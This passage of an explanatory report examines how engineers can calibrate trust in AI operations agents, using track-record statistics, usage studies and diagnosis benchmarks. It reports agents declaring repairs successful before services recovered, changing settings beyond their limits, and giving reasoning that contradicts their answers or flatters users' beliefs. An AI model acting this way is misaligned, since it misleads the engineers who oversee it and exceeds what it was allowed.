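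This argument weakens as the engineer sees more of the agent's work, and it doesn't justify insisting on doing the job by hand when the engineer believes the agent is better and faces the same losses either way. A team could look for this bias by removing the names from past repairs and asking engineers which they would have allowed. If they judge the same repair more harshly once they learn an agent proposed it, and the agent's record is as good as their colleagues', they are probably biased. They may still have other reasons to treat the agent differently, such as wanting a person to answer for the result.

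### Is more trust the goal?

Companies that sell agents benefit when customers trust the agents more, but customers benefit only if the agents deserve that trust. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted an autopilot that had lost its GPS signal, and the ship ran aground. In experiments by Dzindolet and by Dietvorst, people relied more on a system when they were told why it might err or could slightly adjust its output, though neither change made the system better.

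Less trust isn't always safer. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. The result was unexpected, and Lee and See suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. A suspicious engineer who checks every proposal equally may have too little time for the ones that need close review.

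The more useful goal is to calibrate trust separately for each kind of action. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 80 rollbacks, 78 of them right, and 20 database changes, 12 of them right. Overall, 90% of its proposals are right. An engineer who expects 90% accuracy from every proposal is well calibrated on average but trusts the rollbacks too little, since 97.5% are right, and the database changes far too much, since only 60% are.

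Another engineer, after seeing several bad database changes, expects the agent to be wrong 40% of the time on every kind of task. That estimate is correct for database changes but far too high for rollbacks. With the earlier figures and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors, requiring approval for each rollback saves $4,000 on average but costs $5,050, so the agent should perform rollbacks alone. If a wrong database change costs as much as a wrong rollback, requiring approval for each change saves $64,000 on average for the same $5,050.

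Engineers need to ask why the agent's database changes failed before they judge its rollbacks separately. If the agent misunderstood how the database was organised, its rollbacks may be as dependable as before. If it misread when errors began, the same weakness could lead it to roll back the wrong release, and engineers would be right to trust its rollbacks less too.

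## Track record: how much past success proves

The shop's agent got 78 of its 80 rollbacks right, an observed error rate of 2.5%. The approval step is worthwhile only if the agent's true error rate is above 3.2%, but an agent with a true rate well above that could easily get 78 of 80 right by luck. Before the shop drops the approval step, its engineers need to know how strong the evidence from 80 rollbacks is.

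### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has handled n incidents without a mistake. If each incident is an independent trial with the same chance p of failure, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A common convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so

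p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record, and the true rate may be far lower. The table shows how long a clean run the shop would need at five suitable incidents a week.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean incidents needed | Time at five a week |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 6 weeks |
| 3.2% | 94 | 19 weeks |
| 1% | 300 | 14 months |
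| 0.1% | 3,000 | 11.5 years |
| 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 30,000 | 115 years |

Nineteen weeks is a reasonable trial period for rollbacks, but for some other actions the shop would need the record in the table's last row. If a wrong change could do $625,000 of damage, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors can check it for $50 at a quiet time, requiring approval pays for itself unless the agent gets fewer than one in 10,000 changes wrong. Building that record at one shop would take longer than an engineer's lifetime.

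A single mistake makes the trial much longer. With one failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7 ÷ n instead of 3 ÷ n, so the shop would need 148 incidents, or about 30 weeks, to rule out a rate of 3.2%. For the agent with two failures in 80 rollbacks, the bound is 7.7%.

A shop that only wants to keep its average losses low can use a less demanding test. In a Bayesian calculation, the engineer starts with a belief about the error rate and updates it as results come in. If the engineer begins by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after k failures in n incidents the expected error rate is

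(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 30 clean incidents this gives 1 ÷ 32, or 3.1%, just under the break-even rate of 3.2%. The shop could then stop approving rollbacks after six weeks, though it would be only about 64% sure that the true rate was below break-even. For the agent with 78 correct rollbacks out of 80, the expected rate is 3 ÷ 82, or 3.7%, so requiring approval still saves a net amount of about $800 a rollback, even though the observed rate of 2.5% is below break-even.

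The result depends on what the engineer believes about the agent's error rate before the trial. Assuming that a 90% error rate is as likely as a 1% rate is too pessimistic for an agent that has already worked well elsewhere. An engineer who starts with more confidence can finish the trial sooner, but needs some evidence for that confidence.

### Why testing can't establish very high reliability

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem decades ago. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses requirements such as civil aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

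If an observer starts with almost no knowledge of a system and then sees it run for some period without failing, the odds are even that it will run for the same period again. To have even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would have to watch it for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Stronger starting beliefs can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends mostly on those beliefs. For example, an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing can conclude that it has even odds of lasting a million hours only by having given it a 46% chance of doing so before the test began.

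Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command-and-control system for which nearly 12 times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault. If the shop rewrites its agent's instructions after a bad repair, the earlier successes came from a slightly different agent, so a cautious engineer would stop counting many of them.

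Running many copies at once does not solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs in use but can process them quickly in a test. If inputs arrive once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to 16 days. They thought this had little practical value for systems such as flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs a second. It is much more promising for an operations agent, since the shop has only five incidents a week and an agent might work through a recorded one in ten minutes.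 A hundred copies of the agent could get through 30,000 incidents in about two days, but only if the shop had that many recorded.

Few of the shop's actions need to be as reliable as aviation, so the ordinary trial of 94 incidents is often long enough. The harder problem is that an agent's record may not meet the assumptions behind these calculations.

### A new model every few months

The rule of three assumes that the agent in the trial is the one that will do the work. But AI companies release new models every few months. If the shop switches to a new model every four months, each model handles about 87 incidents, too few to complete the trial of 94.

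An engineer might apply the old agent's record to its replacement, reasoning that the new model is almost certainly better. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this can produce overconfidence even when the new system is certain to be at least as good. Suppose the old agent was equally likely to be flawless or to fail 10% of the time, and that the new model would reduce a 10% failure rate to 2%. The new agent then handles 30 incidents without a mistake. An engineer who applied the old beliefs to the new agent would expect it to fail about 0.4% of the time, because 30 incidents would almost certainly have exposed a 10% failure rate. The correct figure is about 0.7%, because the improvement made any flaw harder to find, and 30 incidents would often not expose a 2% failure rate.

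Engineers also can't be certain that a new model is better at every task. Littlewood and colleagues give a formula for the worst case before any testing. If the old model failed 1% of the time and the engineer is 95% sure that the new one is no worse, the expected failure rate could be as high as 6%. Most of that figure comes from the remaining 5% of doubt, because the formula assumes that a worse model would fail every time. A handful of tests would rule that out.

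The shop can get some of those tests by replaying old incidents. Engineers give the new model the logs and metrics from each past failure, let it investigate, and compare its proposed repair with what they later learned about the cause. A shop with a year of records could run about 260 such tests before switching models.

Replaying each incident several times is worthwhile because an agent may not repeat its successes. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on 15 models the same tasks five times each. Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently. But replaying one incident 100 times does not make up for having seen only one incident of that kind.

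If an agent in a replay proposes a rollback for an incident that engineers solved with a restart, the logs don't show whether the rollback would have worked. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses the same difficulty with self-driving cars. When a safety monitor brakes and no crash follows, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary. Researchers have to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually in a simulation, and the answer depends on how accurate the simulation is.

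Another option is to run the new model in recommend-only mode, where the agent investigates each live incident alongside the engineer on call, who makes the repair. This takes little extra effort, and every incident adds to the record without putting the shop at risk. Ideally the engineer would choose a repair before seeing the agent's proposal, since otherwise the two may agree only because the engineer followed the agent. But few engineers would want to ignore a useful suggestion during an outage to get cleaner data. Recommend-only mode also tests only the agent's choice of action, so an agent that correctly recommends a rollback may still run it on the wrong server.

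### Different tasks and linked failures

A record also describes how an agent performs in a particular setting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers had no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another. An agent that has handled 94 payment failures may do worse with a network fault, or at a company that organises its logs differently.

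Engineers can keep a separate record for each kind of action, but this leaves less evidence for each. Twenty database changes without a mistake, for example, rule out only failure rates above about 14%. A combined record is larger, but it includes work only loosely related to the work engineers care about.

Companies could avoid this choice by pooling their records. If 1,000 companies used the same agent and each had five similar incidents a week, they would reach 30,000 in six weeks, well before the next model arrived. Self-driving car companies already collect evidence on this scale. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, noted that Waymo's cars had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously and more than 10 billion in simulation, and that demonstrating very low accident rates might still take more driving than is feasible.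 Pooling seems more useful for software repairs, where a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would often be good enough.

A pooled record is only as reliable as its logs. Salako and Muhammad found that logs that record failures without saying what kind they were can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. At the shop, rolling back a healthy release and overlooking a broken one have different consequences, but a log that records both as "agent wrong" doesn't show how often each happens. A company selling the agent would also have to report the agent's failures as faithfully as its successes.

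The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent, but an agent that misreads one incident will probably misread similar ones, and pooling makes this problem worse. Suppose ten faulty releases caused all 94 of the shop's incidents, and the agent handles every incident from the same release in the same way. The shop then has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3.2% to about 26%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model a system whose result on one test can influence the next. In the extreme case, where the first result determines all the others, a thousand clean tests provide no more evidence than one.

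Teams can partly correct for this by counting separate causes instead of separate alerts, and by replaying past incidents that differ as much as possible. They can also limit the damage from a shared flaw by expanding an agent's permissions gradually. If a widely used logging tool changed its date format, agents at all 1,000 shops might misjudge when their errors began and roll back the wrong release on the same day. If agents were allowed to act at only ten shops, the same flaw would do a hundredth of the damage and teams would still discover it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) describes a similar practice for self-driving cars, called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation on a small scale provides evidence for the next expansion.

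### Rare harmful actions

Most of what an agent does is harmless, so a long and excellent record may contain very little evidence about the actions engineers fear. In its February 2026 study of agent use, Anthropic found that only 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from customers appeared to be irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer.

At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 tool calls takes about eight irreversible actions. If all 1,000 go well, the rule of three puts the overall failure rate below 0.3%, but the upper bound for the irreversible actions alone is about 31%. The agent would have to make nearly 12,000 tool calls to accumulate 94 irreversible ones. An engineer therefore can't conclude from months of faultless log searches that the agent can safely delete data.

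Rabanser and colleagues kept safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would have an excellent average.

Engineers can deliberately collect evidence about rare situations by building a copy of the shop's systems, breaking it in ways that might lead an agent to delete data or change security settings, and watching what the agent does. A hundred staged emergencies may teach them more about how the agent handles deletion than years of ordinary incidents. The failure rate in these drills won't equal the rate in real use, because the engineers chose difficult cases.

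*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict behaviour that a small test is unlikely to reveal. The researchers estimate how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, rather than only counting whether the model misbehaves. The highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of queries grows, so they could forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. The method worked for behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. But a developer has to know which behaviour to look for, and an agent's worst mistake in operations may be one that nobody thought of.

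Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on extreme reliability. Under British guidelines for nuclear power, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record, and plants used separate safety mechanisms to cover the remaining risk. Similarly, an engineer can withhold an agent's permission to delete the customer database instead of waiting 115 years for proof that the agent won't delete it.

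### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic's study also shows how people change their supervision of Claude Code as they build up a record with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions increased as well, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

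Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong or needs redirecting. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

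If a user has run 750 sessions without a disaster, the rule of three puts the rate of disasters below 0.4% of sessions. That would still allow for up to three in the next 750, which may be acceptable on a developer's own machine but not on a live payment system.

Experience may not have changed anyone's mind, though. Suppose 100 people try the agent, and 20 of them let it run freely from the start. If all 20 keep using it but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share who let it run freely rises from 20% to 40%, even though no one has become more trusting. Anthropic compared users at different stages, and people who reach 750 sessions are presumably those who liked the agent most.

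Default settings also contribute. Claude Code asks for approval of each action unless the user changes the setting, so some of the new users who approved everything may not have found that setting yet. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

In Anthropic's separate study of customers' agents, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, perhaps partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified the calls and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

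### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concluded from its study that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, have made similar claims.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of work without stopping nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic argues that better models can't be the only cause and that existing models could already have worked for longer.

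This is reasonable, but the figures describe only the longest 0.1% of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly and people were returning from holiday to more tightly defined work. Turn length is also an awkward measure of autonomy, because a better model may finish the same job sooner.

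Anthropic also found that, among its own staff, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled from August to December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions could mean that staff had been too cautious before. It could also mean that they had trusted the agent about as much as it deserved all along, and gave it more freedom as it improved.

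METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but even the longest turns in practice lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable. METR measured how long the tasks would take a person, without real consequences for failure, and Anthropic measured how long the agent ran. The success rate matters even more, because an agent that fails half the time can be very useful to a developer who tests its work and discards the failures, but its error rate is about 16 times the shop's break-even rate for rollbacks.

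Rabanser and colleagues give a reason to doubt that more capable agents are much more reliable. They tested models released over 24 months, up to mid-2026, on two benchmarks of customer service and general assistant tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to small changes and the ability to predict failure, improved only a little. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The newest models did break safety rules much less often and judge their own chances of success more accurately. The benchmarks contain fewer than 200 tasks between them, and neither involves repairing live systems.

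Agents do less on their own than they could partly because they stop to ask questions. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, most commonly to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains it to ask for clarification. A short run may therefore mean that the agent asked a sensible question rather than that the user didn't trust it.

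Anthropic sells the agent, used its own model to judge much of the data, and benefits if customers let agents do more. It also published the caveats behind most of these criticisms, and no outside researcher has comparable data. An overhang probably exists for much everyday coding, where tests catch many mistakes and mistakes are easy to undo, and it may have grown as models have improved since February. The study is much weaker evidence that on-call engineers are too cautious, because it doesn't measure how often agents make serious errors in production.

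### Who decides what in a session

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examines which kinds of decisions people leave to the agent. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

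Most of these users had therefore handed over much of the work while keeping control of its purpose. The agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, and sometimes more than 100. When it also made most of the planning decisions, the average rose to about 16. At the shop, an engineer with the same habits would decide to return the checkout to the previous version and let the agent work out the commands.

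People also used the agent more for work close to live systems. The share of sessions spent mainly on operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% over the seven months. The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person gives instructions, so it leaves out agents that run with the least supervision.

The results also depended on who was giving the instructions. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the transcript contained firm evidence, such as passing tests or saved code that matched the request. Novices at a task met that standard in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. The gap remained when the researchers compared similar work of similar value. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15% of the time and novices 4%. The researchers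 couldn't see whether the code worked later, and expert users may differ from novices in other ways.

If expertise does cause the difference, part of an agent's track record is due to the people who worked with it. A team whose best engineer has supervised the agent through 94 incidents without a mistake has learned how well the two work together. The agent may do worse with a new colleague on call, and even worse with nobody there to correct it.

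## Verifiability: whether an engineer can check the agent in time

An agent's track record matters less when an engineer can check the proposal in front of them. Verifiability is how easily and reliably a person can confirm that an output or action is right before its consequences set in. It depends on the time available as well as the work involved. A developer may have all afternoon to check a code change, but at the shop every minute spent checking a rollback costs $500 in lost sales.

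### Claims, products and effects

An engineer may have to check a claim, a product or an effect. "The release caused the fault" is a claim about the past, which the engineer can compare with the logs, the metrics and the list of recent changes. A code change with its tests is a product. The engineer can read it, run it on a copy of the system and reject it before it reaches a customer. The effect of a command is what it will change when it runs. Some tools can preview this, but a preview of a rollback might list the files it would replace without showing how the old version will handle orders placed since the release.

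An agent can be right about the cause of a fault and still choose the wrong repair. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested language models and other methods on 302 faults in a demonstration online shop. The strongest language models named the faulty service in 91% to 99.7% of cases but chose a valid repair in only 37% to 60%. Even when a method identified both the service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid repair 40% to 62% of the time. For example, it might correctly report that a service could not look up the addresses of other services, then propose a restart, which would not fix the lookup. The researchers judged each repair against the ones they had marked as valid, so a few of the rejected repairs might have worked. Even so, an engineer who checks only the diagnosis will often miss a bad repair.

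Products are usually the easiest to check because software can run the tests. This may partly explain why developers accept more autonomy in testing than in planning.

### When only the repair can test the diagnosis

The agent at the shop blames the release because payments began to fail within minutes of it and the errors come from payment code that the release changed. But if the card payment company had changed something at the same hour, the errors could appear at the same time and in the same code. The engineer could phone the card company, but may not reach anyone useful at 3 a.m. A test copy of the shop may not help either if it never handles real cards. Rolling back the release may be the quickest way to find out whether it is at fault.

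The agent could start with a partial rollback. Suppose the checkout runs on ten servers and the agent returns one to the old version. If payments succeed there and keep failing on the other nine, the release is very probably to blame. If they fail on all ten, the engineer should look for another cause. This is a much better test than a full rollback, but it still changes a live system.

A successful repair doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right. A rollback also restarts the program, which may clear an unrelated fault for a while, and the card company may recover at the same moment. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 90 problems in running test systems. Each agent submitted a diagnosis and then attempted a repair, without learning whether the diagnosis was right. When the diagnosis was wrong, the repair still worked in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent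 and on whether the researchers had added distracting minor faults. Some agents applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom without understanding the cause. Others noticed that the failure persisted and tried a new hypothesis.

Without the distractions, Claude Code repaired 75.6% of the faults, and in 60.7% of runs it got both the diagnosis and the repair right. So about one successful repair in five followed a wrong diagnosis. The diagnosis was right in 73% of all runs, in only 80% of those where the repair worked, and in 49% of those where it failed.

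A rollback can let customers pay again at 3 a.m. even if nobody knows why it worked. The developers will need to know the next morning, because if they blame the wrong change they may release the real fault again. But before allowing a repair, it makes more sense for an engineer to ask how much harm it would do if the diagnosis were wrong than to insist on a certain diagnosis, which a human colleague often couldn't provide either.

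### The arithmetic of checking

Checking also determines whether an agent saves any work. Suppose a task takes an engineer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, it takes 10 minutes to give the instructions and 20 to check the result, and the engineer has to redo one result in five by hand. The average saving is

time by hand − instructing − checking − (share redone × time by hand)

= 60 − 10 − 20 − (1/5 × 60) = 18 minutes

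If checking takes 45 minutes instead of 20, using the agent takes 7 minutes longer than working without it. The break-even point is 38 minutes of checking.

A better agent saves little time if checking stays slow. Even an agent that never made a mistake would save only 5 minutes on this task if the engineer spent 45 minutes checking each result. To save much more time, the engineer has to check faster or check less.

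Checking less can be sensible. An engineer who skips the 20-minute check also avoids the 12 minutes of redoing work, and saves 32 minutes per task. But one task in five then contains an unnoticed mistake. If the check would have caught them all, skipping it saves time only when an unnoticed mistake leads to less than 32 ÷ 1/5 = 160 minutes of extra work. For an agent that is wrong once in a hundred tasks, the same calculation gives about 34 hours. As agents improve, it makes sense to reserve slow checks for work in which a mistake would do serious damage.

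A faster check can justify an approval step that would otherwise cost more than it saves. A ten-minute review of the rollback costs the shop $5,050, so it pays for itself only if the agent is wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If the agent presents its evidence clearly enough for the engineer to check it in two minutes and still catch 80% of the errors, the review costs $1,010 and pays for itself when the agent is wrong more than about 0.6% of the time. If software can run an equally good check in seconds, the shop can keep the check without waking the engineer.

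### Why shown reasoning is not enough

When an agent shows its reasoning, engineers have a better reason to let it recommend actions than to let it act on its own. The explanation can prevent a bad rollback only if someone reads it before the agent acts. If the agent acts without approval, the engineer reads the explanation afterwards, when it may help to repair the damage.

The argument also assumes that people who read an explanation can tell whether the answer is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this on three sets of tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was correct.

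Suppose a fluent explanation makes the shop's engineer more likely to approve rollbacks, so that they catch 60% of wrong ones instead of 80% and reject 5% of right ones instead of 10%. If the agent is wrong 5% of the time, the engineer's review then goes from a net gain of $100 per rollback to a net loss of $475.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) presents evidence that some explanations can make people less likely to accept wrong answers. The paper starts from the observation that the effort needed to do a task varies widely, as does the effort needed to check an explanation. People have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as long as doing the task themselves.

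*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. One example is deciding whether a maze has a way out. If the AI just answers "yes", people have to solve the maze themselves or take its word. If it also highlights a path, they can check whether the path crosses a wall. A bad path doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, so the explanation makes it easier to confirm a right answer than to refute a wrong one.

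Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answers and confidence scores. Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and five successes are not many, but the pattern is clear enough to make engineers wary of explanations that seem plausible but that they can't verify.

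An explanation may also be unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its answer. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) describes a "trace-output gap", in which a model's written reasoning supports one conclusion but its final answer gives another. For example, the reasoning might find that another factor explains a pattern, while the answer still accepts the original causal claim. The paper proposes an automatic check that rejects such answers, as well as answers supported only by the user's existing belief. This could help at the shop, where the agent may just agree with an engineer who types "I think it's the release". But comparing the reasoning with the answer can't detect reasoning that the model made up afterwards to match it.

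Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision. To approve one rollback, the engineer needs to know whether the release broke the checkout, and how the model arrived at that diagnosis hardly matters. Faithfulness matters more when engineers want to predict what the agent will do in other incidents, as they must before letting it act alone.

### Evidence the model did not write

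An engineer can check the agent's explanation, which is text from the model, against evidence from elsewhere, such as a line in the payment service's log, a passing test or the replay of a failed payment. At the shop, the agent could run a payment that failed at 2:55 a.m. through the old and new versions on a test copy. If only the new version fails, the engineer has good reason to blame the release without having to judge the agent's prose.

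Evidence can mislead too, particularly if the agent selects it. The agents in *SREGym* tended to assume that the first plausible anomaly was the failure they were looking for. In several cases they found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit their diagnosis. An engineer with two minutes to check a diagnosis may therefore learn more by looking for one fact that would contradict it than by rereading the facts that support it.

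Tests also miss problems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that 7.8% of the code changes counted as correct on a popular coding benchmark failed the developers' own tests. *DataTrace* (2026) cites another study, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the coding runs that passed their tests had reached a correct change through chaotic or unverified steps. Such steps give little confidence that the agent will get the next task right.

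Engineers can also check what an agent looked at, because the software that runs its tool calls can record them. If the agent reports that it ruled out the card company, the record shows whether it looked. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used such records to score investigations. It captured 754 faults so every agent could examine the same evidence, and listed the facts an investigator would have to establish in each case. GPT-5, a 2025 model, named the right cause without establishing all of those facts in 33% of cases on a demonstration shop and 29% on a train-ticket service. No model was right more than 78% of the time on the shop, so at least two-fifths of GPT-5's correct diagnoses there lacked complete support.

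*Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports a similar gap on another benchmark, OpenRCA 2.0. Agents correctly named a faulty service in 76.0% of cases but traced the failure along a verified path in only 61.5%. An experienced engineer may also recognise a familiar failure without completing every check, so a short investigation isn't always a poor one, but it leaves the remaining checks to whoever approves the repair.

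### How well agents diagnose faults in 2026

The more often agents get a diagnosis wrong, the more checking it needs. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) tests agents on 335 failures from three companies' software systems. According to Gopal and Krishnan's *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026), each question covers half an hour of data, or about two gigabytes. The agent may have to name the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began, to within a minute. It gets full marks only if every requested detail is right. The best agent scored 11% in January 2025. LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 35%.

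ITBench-AA, from IBM and the testing company Artificial Analysis, has 59 incidents. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any of the causes. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its answers that are right, so an agent that names the one real cause and one false one gets 50%. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026) reported a top score of 47% in May, and by late November Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* listed a top score of 56%.

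*RCA Bench*, from the observability software vendor Edge Delta, gives a very different impression. The table shows the best result on each test.

| Test | What the agent has to identify | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, as reported by Gopal and Krishnan | Every requested detail of the cause | 34% to 47%, depending on the system |
| ITBench-AA | All the causes, with marks lost for false ones | 56% |
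| Cloud-OpsBench | The faulty component and the type of fault | 78% on the shop, 68% on the ticket service |
| SREGym | The cause, its details and its scope | 73% |
| RCA Bench | The root cause, as graded by Edge Delta | 100% |

Scores ranged from 34% to 100%, probably more because the tests differed in case difficulty and strictness of marking than because they used different models. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both got everything right on RCA Bench, so that test can no longer distinguish the best models. An agent can score low on ITBench-AA and still give many useful answers. A list of two suspected causes, one of them correct, saves an engineer a lot of searching, but an agent that acted on both would make one unnecessary repair to a live system.

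Agents also perform much better with local knowledge. Gopal and Krishnan extracted rules for telling faults apart from an agent's mistakes on one installation of a system, then gave them to the agent on a second installation. Its score rose from 14% to 36%. Rules that the researchers wrote with an AI assistant's help raised it only to 24%. Engineers who complain about having to supply context may be right that their agent needs it.

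Agents do worst on unfamiliar kinds of fault. In one *SREGym* problem, reads from a disk failed intermittently. Two of the agents attempted it three times each, and every time they blamed the application's code and never proposed examining the disk.

*Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on complete repairs. Fu and colleagues set 20 tasks on running systems and collected 3,000 attempts. A repair passed only if the service worked under continuing traffic for three minutes, the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault's trigger, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted limits. The best combination of model and setting passed 64.3% of the time.

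The agents made their first correct change quickly, after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of attempts they made every change that the researchers' solution required, but only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of those that failed did so because the agent declared success before the service had recovered, for example while a queue was still clearing or duplicate records left by the fault still needed attention. Most of the others failed a safety check, often because the agent kept changing settings after it had fixed the problem.

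"The checkout is fixed" therefore needs checking as much as "the release broke it". It is much easier to check, because software can watch whether payments succeed for the next few minutes. Monitoring can't prevent a bad repair, but it can wake the engineer before the damage spreads.

Fu and colleagues cite a July 2026 test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the faults, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. That is one more reason for the shop to treat database changes differently from rollbacks.

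### Whether review can keep up

Agents can write code faster than people can read it, so many developers fear that mistakes will get through. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The company's total pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

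| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Human review did not keep up, so the company moved much of the work to software, and the remaining human reviewers approved changes without comment more often. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

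The automated reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. Human review may also never have stopped many of the mistakes that lead to a reversal, since about half of all pull requests got a silent approval both before and after. Or code quality may have fallen in ways that reversals don't reveal. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain, and they conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly. The company was also unusually well placed to benefit from AI, with many new projects and no limit on spending.

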